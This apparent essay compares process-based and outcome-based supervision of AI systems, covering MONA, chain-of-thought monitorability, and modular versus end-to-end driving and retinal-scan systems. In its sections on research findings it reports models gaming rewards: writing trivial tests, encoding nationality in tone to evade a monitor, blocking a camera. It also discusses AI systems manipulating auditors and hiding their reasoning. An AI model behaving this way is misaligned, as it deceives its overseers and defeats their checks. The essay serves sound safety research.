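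People can demonstrate or rate each of these steps separately, so nobody has to train the system on whether patients later felt better. Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for breaking a long task into short, meaningful ones this way. An AI system can also divide the task, because people can judge the division it proposes.

The first of Ought's two claims for this approach is that it works where outcomes are unavailable. A developer who wants to train a system to predict a vaccine's effects decades ahead, or to advise on AI policy, cannot wait for the results. Outcomes are much easier to collect for short tasks, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in brief conversations. Ought therefore worries that outcome-based training will improve persuasion faster than long-range planning.

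The second claim is that AI systems will have less reason to game the measures people use. If a company trains a business adviser on financial returns, the adviser may learn to do anything that raises the recorded figure, including corrupting the records. Under process supervision, a manager judges each proposed decision in advance, and the company does not use later returns in training. This protects the company only if the manager understands the proposals, because the adviser can game her approval if she approves whatever sounds impressive.

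### The arithmetic of review

Dividing a task creates more places for something to go wrong. Suppose the iron review has 20 steps, each of which is correct 98% of the time, independently of the others. If the answer is right only when every step is, the chance of success is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

A reviewer who catches and corrects 80% of the errors reduces the error rate per step from 2% to 0.4%, so the chance becomes

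(1 − 0.02 × 0.2)²⁰ = 0.996²⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The benefit depends heavily on the quality of the review.

| Review of the 20 steps | Chance that all are correct |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Corrects 80% of errors | 92% |
| Corrects 80% of errors but spoils 1% of correct steps | 76% |
| Corrects 80% of errors in 15 steps and none in the other 5 | 85% |
| Two independent reviewers, each correcting 80% of errors | 98% |
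| Two reviewers who miss the same errors | 92% |

A reviewer that spoils even 1% of the correct steps does a lot of damage because there are so many correct steps. A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors the first one misses, which is doubtful if both are copies of the same language model.

In the fourth row, the reviewer cannot judge five of the steps, perhaps because they require advanced statistics. Those steps are probably harder for the AI system too. If it gets each one right only 90% of the time, the chance of success falls to 56%.

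Errors can also be correlated across steps. Suppose the system's only possible mistake is misreading the question, which happens 2% of the time and spoils all 20 steps. It then succeeds 98% of the time without any review, but reviewing the steps one by one may not catch the remaining failures. If the system has wrongly assumed that a patient is not pregnant, a competent search for studies of adults who are not pregnant will look fine to someone who reviews only that step.

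### Early experiments with school mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision using a language model with 70 billion weights. They trained one version to imitate worked solutions written by people. They gave another only five worked examples, then trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer.

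The two versions got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 22.3% with process supervision and 23.5% with outcome supervision. Among solutions that ended in the right answer, human readers found a wrong step in 11.4% of the process-supervised ones and 19.8% of the outcome-supervised ones. In one flawed solution, the model wrote "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" and still calculated the correct number of masks. The readers often disagreed, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

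Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which are networks that score solutions so that software can pick the best one. When a reward model was trained only on final answers, its scores matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, more often than they matched the final-answer labels used to train it (77%). The researchers warned that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where wrong reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. In other fields, bad behaviour may help a system get a high rating, for example by manipulating users into reporting that they are satisfied.

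*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more human labels. People judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of test questions. The researchers trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct, then scored each solution by multiplying these probabilities, as in the calculation for the iron review.

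When this reward model chose among many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but step labels still gave better results in a smaller experiment with identical solutions.

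Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. However, they trained only the reward model and did not use it to improve the model that wrote the solutions. The people labelling the steps could also see the correct final answer. The experiment therefore supports process supervision for mathematics but does not test Ought's claim about tasks whose outcomes nobody knows.

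### The return to final answers

Later reasoning models nevertheless learned mainly from final answers. DeepSeek-R1, for example, reached strong results through reinforcement learning on outcomes. Software can easily check the answer to a mathematics problem, while labelling the steps takes people a great deal of work.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) provided theoretical support for this choice in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They proved that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible steps, the extra difficulty of learning from outcomes grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. For 20 steps, a polynomial factor such as the square of the number of steps would be 400, whereas an exponential factor such as 2²⁰ would be over a million. Many researchers had believed that learning from outcomes was fundamentally harder, because someone told only that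 a 20-step solution is wrong can't tell which step was at fault.

A factor of 400 could still matter in practice, so the theorem does not show that the two methods are equally efficient. It also assumes that an outcome is available and worth maximising, and Ought's two claims concern cases where one of these assumptions fails.

The same paper explains how to derive a score for each step from outcomes. Let V(s) be the model's usual chance of eventual success from situation s, and Q(s, a) its chance after taking step a. The advantage of the step is

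A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

If the model normally succeeds 50% of the time from some point, but 70% of the time after a particular step, that step has an advantage of 0.2. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage is an optimal reward for steps, while Q, the success rate after the step, can mislead when used alone. A poor step in an easy problem may have a higher Q than an excellent step in a hard one.

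Research methods now often combine the two kinds of supervision in this way, and *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several. Math-Shepherd has a model continue many times from a given step and scores the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. RL Tango uses only outcome rewards to train a model that judges steps. *LeanPRM* itself uses the proof assistant Lean as the basis for labelling steps in proofs written in ordinary language. The companies that build the leading models may use other combinations.

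Deriving step scores from outcomes saves human labour but loses the protection against gaming. If corrupting the company's records raises the measured return, the step that corrupts them will receive a high score.

### What judging steps can and cannot prevent

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, analyses a version of the idea that he learned from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The AI system thinks in a sealed environment and then proposes one step in the outside world, such as sending an email. An auditor occasionally pauses the system and judges the proposed step before the system takes it. Training then changes only the thinking that led to that proposal, and the results of earlier emails do not affect the training.

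Byrnes agrees that having auditors judge proposals in advance prevents one dangerous process, because training then never rewards a system for what its power-seeking achieved. Otherwise, a system might gain a little money or influence without anyone noticing, do better at its task as a result, and be rewarded for it. Over many rounds, training could turn it into a skilled, secretive power-seeker.

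But the system still learns to persuade the auditors, perhaps with false explanations that they cannot check. Byrnes considers this much less dangerous than manipulating them into helping it escape. He worries more about the thinking between proposals, which may last for hours and which nobody has to inspect. A system may acquire long-term goals of its own because they usually help it predict what auditors will like. In an unfamiliar situation, it might act on those goals against the auditors' wishes, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Ought's version may protect better against this, because it also tries to limit unreadable computation.

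The approach could also make a system much less capable. Byrnes imagines a system designing an aeroplane that proposes asking a bolt supplier how it tempers its steel. To recognise this as the best next step, the auditor would need to know the project almost as well as the system does. If the system says it is unsure about a laser safety rule and proposes buying the official standard for $225, the auditor also cannot tell whether it already knows the answer.

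Byrnes expects these drawbacks to be so severe for advanced AI that a system trained this way might achieve nothing significant. But he assumes that such AI will learn more like a human brain than like a language model, and he says he may have missed good counter-arguments.

### MONA and its experiments

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the idea in 2025 under the name MONA, for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In a discussion of the blog post *MONA* by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, one of the researchers confirmed that it was the idea Byrnes had described. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to increase the total of all present and future rewards:

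r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

MONA trains action i only on its own reward and an approval score:

rᵢ + approvalᵢ.

The approval score is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this prediction without seeing the consequences.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) first applied the method to programming. A language model wrote tests that defined what a program should do, and then wrote the program. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered difficult cases. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point, and the program then earns 1 point on the easy tests or 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests by 2 points to 1.6. MONA trains the test-writing only on the reward for the tests, which is 1 point either way, so the model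 has no reason to choose easy ones.

In the experiment, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote trivial tests, and its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA did better on those hidden tests. Both models received the same feedback at each step, so that feedback alone did not prevent the problem. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, MONA kept the reward for the program from influencing how the model wrote its tests.

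In the second experiment, a model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to nearly perfect decisions, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the rewritten texts. The model had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and to base its decision on the tone. With MONA, accuracy stayed close to 70%, the best possible without using nationality.

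The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box fall in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the team's published data, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated this way in 91.5% of cases. Agents trained with MONA cheated in 0% and completed the task as intended in 99.9%.

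Those approval scores came from a perfect model of the desired behaviour, which a real overseer would not have. Heath replaced them with the predictions of trained classifiers. The best version never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agent for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have had too little training. The pilot does not settle whether learned approval can be both safe and useful.

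Approval also has to be independent of results. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval score on what happened when a frozen copy of a model made the decision, and the hidden use of nationality returned. For the same reason, MONA cannot use step labels like Math-Shepherd's, which come from checking whether a step leads to the correct answer.

Even when MONA works, a system trained with it will usually score lower on the measured reward, because it does not try to maximise the total. It may also miss strategies that are excellent but hard to understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as Move 37, that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model sometimes wrote a program that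 only listed the expected answer to each test.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor. They intended it for later systems whose results people cannot reliably evaluate. Their language-model experiments used tasks with only two steps, so the experiments do not show how well an overseer could follow a project as long as Byrnes's aeroplane design.

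### Whether written reasoning is the real intermediate result

In the loan experiment, the rewritten application was certainly the real intermediate result, because the model saw nothing else when deciding. But people could read every word and still miss the code in its tone, much as a concept's number in an image network can carry hidden information. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned points, and the model still hid it. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality. If so, hidden reasoning can arise even when there is no monitor to evade.

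Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a text that works through the problem, before they answer. But they also perform calculations that never appear in the text, and Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that most of the reasoning may happen in those calculations. A reviewer could therefore approve every written step of an answer that the model reached in another way. This matters a great deal if the reviewer wants to know why a model recommended a loan or a drug, though it would not matter for a machine-checked proof.

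Chains of thought can still reveal a lot. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring them for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warn that the method misses some cases and may stop working as training changes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than watching only actions and final outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought, which suggested they would struggle to hide their reasoning on purpose.

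Later evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a November study by Wang and colleagues, examined how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control their chain of thought. Models did better without written reasoning if their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some changes in network design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. The March study had found that control fell with more training after the initial stage, so the effect probably depends on the details of that training.

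Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these are imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but expect monitoring to become harder as models become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute likewise reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link with text prediction and asks all leading companies to publish their own figures. Developers would find this trend hard to avoid because better text prediction is the main aim of a language model's initial training.

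Extra training may help when a model's chain of thought becomes less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a method that encourages the chain of thought to contain as much information as possible about the model's output. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model does not learn to evade one. It largely restored the usefulness of monitoring in models whose chains of thought had become less informative, and it made safety-related behaviour easier to predict in ordinary models on three benchmarks. However, a chain of thought can predict a decision without giving the real reason for it. For example, a chain of thought that emphasises a loan applicant's low disposable income may make her rejection easy to predict, even if the real reason was her nationality.

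## Modular and end-to-end designs in driving and medicine

In driving and eye medicine, intermediate results can be easier to check than written reasoning. A person can compare a list of nearby road users with the camera images, or a map of retinal tissue with the scan behind it. Engineers have also built systems that don't produce these intermediate results, so researchers can compare the two designs.

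### From camera to steering wheel

The classical driving system is a chain of separate modules. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, divides it into five stages:

- Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light.
- Perception turns the data into a list of objects, lanes and signals.
- Prediction estimates what other road users will do next.
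- Planning chooses a path.
- Control turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration.

Suppose a car brakes too late for a child who runs into the road after a ball. Engineers can look up whether the perception module listed the child, and whether the prediction module predicted that she would stay on the pavement. But each object on the list is typically just a box with a label such as "pedestrian", so the planner may receive no information about the ball. Errors also pass from one module to the next. If the perception module classifies a red light as green, even a perfect planner will drive through it.

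At the other extreme, a single network converts camera images into steering commands. Kapse gives ALVINN, from 1989, as an early example. Its inputs were a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarser laser image, which fed 29 hidden units and then 46 output units that indicated how sharply to turn. If ALVINN steered off the road, the only intermediate results its engineers could inspect were the values of the 29 unnamed hidden units, rather than a list of objects.

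UniAD (2023) combined modular and end-to-end design. Different parts of one network track objects, map the road, forecast movements and predict which areas will be occupied. Training adjusts all the parts together to improve the final path. People can view each part's output, but the planner does not rely on those outputs alone. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that the parts are connected by "queries", lists of learned numbers that carry richer information than boxes and lines. The occupancy prediction does affect the path directly. According to *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), a final step moves the path away from areas predicted to be occupied.

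*PLAN-S* (2026) gives the planner a readable map with separate layers for moving obstacles, fixed obstacles, off-road areas and drivable space. The planner also receives the hidden features from which the network made the map, so the map shows only part of the planner's input, as in a concept bottleneck with a side channel.

### Benchmark scores with and without readable maps

Many recent planners are trained without labelled objects or road maps. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GGDriver*, describe one that proposes 64 paths, examines the parts of the camera images that each path would cross, and picks the path with the highest predicted score. They tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans for recorded scenes. The score of a plan is

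N · D · (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12,

where N penalises collisions that are the car's fault and D penalises leaving the drivable area. P rewards progress, T rewards keeping a margin of time before any possible collision, and C rewards comfort. A plan that leaves the road has D = 0 and scores nothing, however smooth it is. The benchmark reports the average as a number out of 100.

| Driver | Object or map labels in training | NAVSIM score |
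|---|---|---|
| UniAD (2023) | yes | 83.4 |
| DiffusionDrive (2025) | yes | 88.1 |
| GGDriver (2026) | no | 94.2 |
| DriveZero (2026) | no | 94.8 |
| Human | – | 94.8 |

*DriveZero* (2026) equalled the human score without copying human driving. Its planner learned from a teacher model that had itself learned by reinforcement.

The table does not show that readable maps hold a planner back, because the newer planners also start from much better image networks, pretrained on huge collections of pictures. Human labels also influenced GGDriver indirectly, since it learned to rank its paths from scores that the benchmark's code computed using the positions of the other cars and the road edges.

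A near-human score on NAVSIM doesn't mean that a system drives almost as well as a human, because NAVSIM's recorded traffic doesn't react to the car. In Bench2Drive, a simulation in which the car's actions affect what happens next, GGDriver succeeded on 45.0% of 220 short routes and UniAD on 16.4%.

A fairer test keeps the planner the same and changes only the labels. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (*Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, 2026) trained the TransFuser planner with and without the requirement to map the road and detect other road users. They also trained versions whose internal features had to resemble those of a large pretrained vision model, using five different vision models. They scored the planners on a newer version of NAVSIM.

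| Training | No vision model | Least helpful vision model | Most helpful vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| With maps and objects | 83.6 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| Without | 82.6 | 86.4 | 89.1 |

TransFuser scored slightly higher when it was required to produce maps and objects. The gain was 1.0 point without a vision model and 0.2 points when the best results are compared. A second planner, DiffusionDrive, scored between 91.3 and 91.9 with the requirement and 92.3 without it. Differences this small could be chance, so the experiment suggests that producing readable maps barely reduces a planner's performance, if at all, though people still have to label the training data.

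However, both planners can still use the hidden features when choosing a path. Making the planner depend on a separate perception stage may reduce performance more. *UniTeD* (2026) reports that combining perception and planning in one framework raised the NAVSIM score by 2.8 points over a separate set-up.

A second experiment, from Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues' *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026), shows that performance can drop when designers decide which information matters. Software identified sky, plants and buildings in the camera image and suppressed them before the planner's network processed it. On a set of difficult scenes, the score fell from 46.3 to 42.9. The researchers suggest that the early layers of the network benefit from receiving the whole image.

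They had more success when they used perception software only during training, as a teacher that helped the network learn which internal features to suppress. Average scores rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points for all six planners they tried, though for the planner that had scored 46.3, the gain was smaller than the variation between training runs. This method provides some of the benefit of perception labels, but it produces no extra output for a person to read because the engineers remove the teacher before the car drives.

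A planner that uses only readable information can also do well if that information is accurate. PDM-Closed chooses paths by handwritten rules and receives the true positions of all objects. Zhang, Tian and colleagues list its score on the difficult scenes as 56.6, while the best camera-based planner in either their study or Sun and colleagues' scored 50.9. On ordinary scenes PDM-Closed scores 89.1, below GGDriver. *Old-School Planners* points out that PDM-Closed ranks its options with a function that closely resembles the benchmark's metric, which probably inflates its scores. Its score on the difficult scenes still suggests that an accurate list of objects can be enough for good planning there, and that much of the difficulty lies in producing that list from camera images.

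### A safe distance that does not depend on the planner

Engineers can also place a formal limit on a learned planner without making the planner readable. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed such a limit, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. According to Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, RSS aims to prove mathematically that complying with its rules prevents collisions.

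For a car following another, RSS requires a gap of at least

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond and may accelerate by up to a in the meantime. It then brakes by at least b, while the front car brakes by at most B.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can and stops after 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The rear car speeds up for half a second, covering 10.25 metres and reaching 21 metres per second. It then brakes gently and needs another 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop. It travels 65.4 metres in total, so it must start at least 40.4 metres behind, a gap of about two seconds.

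A program can apply this rule to any planner. It measures the gap between the two cars and their speeds, and if the gap is too small, it makes the car brake regardless of the path the planner proposed. The program doesn't have to analyse the network, whereas engineers must do so to find a certificate for a learned controller. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars following the RSS model do not collide in the direction of travel. The proof also applies to code generated from the model.

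The guarantee depends on the chosen numbers. On a wet road where the rear car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the required gap grows to 58.8 metres, so a car that kept 40.4 metres could crash. If the front car hits a fallen tree and stops at once, the rear car needs the full 65.4 metres. A company could also shrink the gap to 12.8 metres by assuming that its car always brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and that assumption might be false even though the theorem would still be correct.

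The formula also depends on accurate measurements, so the perception system remains part of the trusted base. It depends on other drivers' cooperation as well, because a car that follows the RSS rules can still be hit from behind by one that doesn't. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the promise of RSS as zero accidents if all cars in traffic follow the rules.

### How companies describe their systems

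Waymo used to rely on many specialised modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for tracking cars. In 2026 it called this arrangement unmaintainable at scale and said it had moved to fewer, larger models. In December 2025 Waymo described its main model as having three parts. The first combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The second is a slower vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, for example, this model can prompt the car to take another route. The third part uses the other two to predict what other road users will do and to produce maps and possible paths.

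The parts of Waymo's model exchange learned numerical representations, as in UniAD. The model also produces readable lists of objects and road features, which Waymo uses to check paths in the car, run simulations, and grade the driving. These lists show what the system detected, but they do not fully explain why it chose a particular path.

Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a more modular design. It divides driving into sensing, planning and acting, with one or more models for each, and lets engineers develop each layer independently. Cameras, radar and lidar provide overlapping information in case one of them fails. RSS supplies safety principles that, in Mobileye's view, "don't need to be learned". Mobileye still calls its approach a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms.

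*Autonomous Decisions*, by Mobileye's leaders Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, describes their rival Tesla's system as one network that turns images into driving decisions without intermediary steps or "glue code", the handwritten code that connects modules. Their presentation *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* classes Tesla as end-to-end, and Waymo and Mobileye as compound systems. These labels can overlap, because "end-to-end" describes how a system learns and "compound" describes what it is made of. Waymo fits both, since its model is also trained end to end.

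The car maker GM also presents its design as a middle path. Its *Compound AI* (2026) says the approach combines learning from large amounts of data with safety and interpretability. All these accounts come from companies that sell or plan to sell the systems, and none includes a test of the same car with and without the readable parts.

Slower reasoning models are also becoming common in driving systems. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that Mobileye is adding a layer for contextual reasoning above the one that makes immediate decisions. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving systems, warns that the reasoning such models write out may be only loosely connected to the final path. A chatbot's chain of thought can be just as loosely connected to its answer.

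### Waymo's crash record and freeway suspension

Waymo has the most evidence from real roads. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

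This is strong evidence that Waymo's whole operation has been safer than human driving on the roads it serves. It is much weaker evidence about the architecture, because Waymo differs from a human driver in many other ways. Its cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and remote staff can help when a car has trouble. To isolate the effect of the readable object lists or the checking layer, Waymo would have to compare its cars with otherwise identical ones that lack them. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that the software and vehicles keep changing. The 270 million miles therefore combine the records of different versions.

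On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered an active construction closure on 5 November, and in a separate incident a car had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. It paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but continued on city streets.

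The incidents show that the checking layer did not keep the cars out of a closed area, but not whether the cars failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and chose a bad path anyway. An end-to-end system without a checking layer might have made the same mistake more or less often, but no comparable fleet drove the same roads, so the two designs can't be compared on this point. A distance rule like the one in RSS would not have helped if the closed lanes were empty, because a car can keep a safe gap from every other vehicle and still enter a closed lane.

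Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier pause and a round of corrections, yet the department found that cars kept entering construction zones. Readable intermediate results are supposed to make faults easier to find and repair, but here the first repair was not enough. Fixing the problem might have taken even longer with a system that nobody could inspect.

### A retinal scan in two steps

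Medicine has a stricter example of a readable step. Optical coherence tomography uses reflected light to make cross-sectional images of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. In 2018 De Fauw and colleagues, from Moorfields Eye Hospital and DeepMind, built a system that reads these scans with two networks. According to *Advances in treatment and diagnosis of vision impairment*, the first network marks the signs of disease in the scan, and the second interprets the result and recommends an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only.

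The first network produces a map of the tissues, which a doctor can compare with the scan. If the network has marked a shadow as fluid, she can see the mistake and distrust the recommendation. The second network receives only the map, without the original scan or the kind of hidden features that planners in most driving hybrids can also use. A doctor cannot tell from the map how the second network weighs what is marked on it.

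*The Classification of Common Macular Diseases Using Deep Learning* (Kaothanthong, Limwattanayingyong and colleagues, 2023) summarises the results of De Fauw and colleagues, who trained the first network on 877 scans and the second on 14,884. The final system averaged the outputs of five copies of each network and was 94.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% and 93.2% for the two best retina specialists.

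The division also helped when De Fauw and colleagues moved to a different type of scanner. Images from another machine can look different enough to cause errors in a network, but a tissue map means the same thing whichever machine made the scan. They therefore retrained only the first network, and the referrals remained accurate. With a single end-to-end network, they would probably have had to collect many new scans with known diagnoses.

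Their system had no end-to-end version to compare it with, so we cannot tell from its accuracy whether the map helped or hurt. Kaothanthong and colleagues made that comparison with 14,327 images from a hospital in Bangkok. They trained three versions of the same kind of image network to sort scans into seven groups, five of them specific diseases. One version received the cleaned-up scan. The other two received a scan that software had divided into regions, either by colouring each type of tissue or by tracing the boundaries between layers.

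| Input to the classifier | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 62.6% | 93.1% |
| Coloured tissue map | 72.9% | 93.9% |
| Traced boundaries | 71.4% | 94.8% |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, averaged over the seven groups. Accuracy looks much higher because it treats each group as a separate yes-or-no question. A program that always answered "no" would be right six times out of seven, or 86% of the time, without finding a single case.

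The visible step improved the results in this study, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. All three versions scored 97% on the area under the curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks true cases above others. The paper also gives two p-values for the gain in accuracy from traced boundaries, 0.059 in the abstract and 0.049 in the text, which fall on either side of the usual limit for statistical significance. The researchers used one brand of scanner and did not test the classifiers on patients from other hospitals.

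The coloured map is easier to read than the other because it labels the tissues, but it replaces the texture of each layer with a flat colour. Kaothanthong and colleagues suspect that this loss explains its slightly lower accuracy. The coloured map still found slightly more of the true cases, so the study does not show that it was worse overall.

The classifier in this comparison was ResNet50, a network design from 2015. In Zhang, Tian and colleagues' driving experiment, the advantage of perception labels almost disappeared once the planner learned from the best pretrained vision models. The same could happen with retinal scans. The map would then be useful mainly because doctors can check it and because it makes changing scanners easier.

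## The general case for end-to-end learning and the replies to it

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Experiments like the one with retinal scans compare designs using the networks and computers of their day. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over decades, general methods that exploit growing computing power always end up beating methods based on human knowledge.

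Sutton describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes their system. In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Neural networks later did better still with even less built-in knowledge.

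The winning systems also contained human design. Sutton had pointed out in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that the chess program Deep Blue used a hand-tuned function to score positions. Image networks used convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in a picture, so the network does not have to learn to recognise a cat separately in each corner. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that networks without convolution would need many times more computation to learn the same thing from data, and that much of the human work had moved into designing networks and labelling training images.

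Brooks is right that human design has not disappeared, but the success of convolution does little to support concept layers or modular pipelines, because convolution produces no intermediate results that people can read. The bitter lesson also applies to some of these designs more than others. A list of ten knee concepts or a handwritten driving planner contains human ideas about how to solve a problem, which is what Sutton objects to. A rule against paying refunds to unidentified customers states what the shop wants, so more computing power would not make it obsolete.

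### How structure fares as computing power grows

Researchers can test the lesson by measuring how a system's error falls as they spend more computation on training. The error often follows

L(C) = L∞ + F · C^(−γ),

where C is the amount of computation, F and γ are constants that depend on the design, and L∞ is the error that no amount of computation removes. Suppose L∞ is zero and γ is 0.25. If built-in knowledge only halves F, a rival without it needs 2⁴, or 16, times as much computation to catch up, and cheaper computers will eventually provide that. But if the knowledge raises γ to 0.35, its advantage grows by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in computation. Knowledge that raises L∞ produces Sutton's pattern, in which a design starts well and then gets stuck.

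In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) measured these constants for networks that predict the forces on atoms. When a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it. Designers can build this symmetry into a network or let the network learn it. They trained four designs on 34 million examples and found that γ was larger in the designs with more built-in symmetry, so the lead of those designs grew with computation, contrary to the bitter lesson's prediction. Penalising the network for breaking the symmetry did not bring the same benefit. However, every model had to fit in the memory of a single processor, so the trend might change at a much larger scale.

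Other evidence from the same field supports Sutton. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite protein-folding programs that perform well without built-in rotational symmetry, and *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes that molecular researchers are again relaxing or dropping such symmetries. It adds that even transformers have a built-in symmetry, because they treat their inputs as an unordered set unless they receive information about position. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, notes that structure usually requires extra computation. It suggests adding structure only if this reduces the error more than using the same computation to train a simpler network on more data.

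A list of concepts is a human summary that may leave something out, unlike rotational symmetry, which is an exact fact about molecules. The most relevant evidence for concept layers is therefore the experiment with Steerling's design, in which the layer reduced performance only slightly over a thousandfold range of computing power.

Sutton has since qualified his lesson in some ways. In a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he said search and learning had "totally won", but he also called the lesson an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next. He doubts that language models are a good example of the lesson, because they use enormous amounts of computation but also absorb human knowledge from text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In July 2026 he repeated that built-in human knowledge holds AI back in the long run,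 as Hu (2026) reports in the Chinese article *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*.

Sutton has also co-founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build such systems, so he now has a commercial interest in the argument. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder believe that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. If they are right, a safety guarantee based on a fixed world model would gradually lose its value.

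### What an intermediate result can lose

A mathematical argument for end-to-end learning needs no history. Let X be the input, Y the right answer, and Z an intermediate result that a program computes from X alone. Mutual information I, the measure behind the definition of leakage in concept layers, satisfies

I(X; Y) = I(Z; Y) + I(X; Y | Z).

The last term is what the input still reveals about the answer to somebody who already has the intermediate result. It cannot be negative, so

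I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

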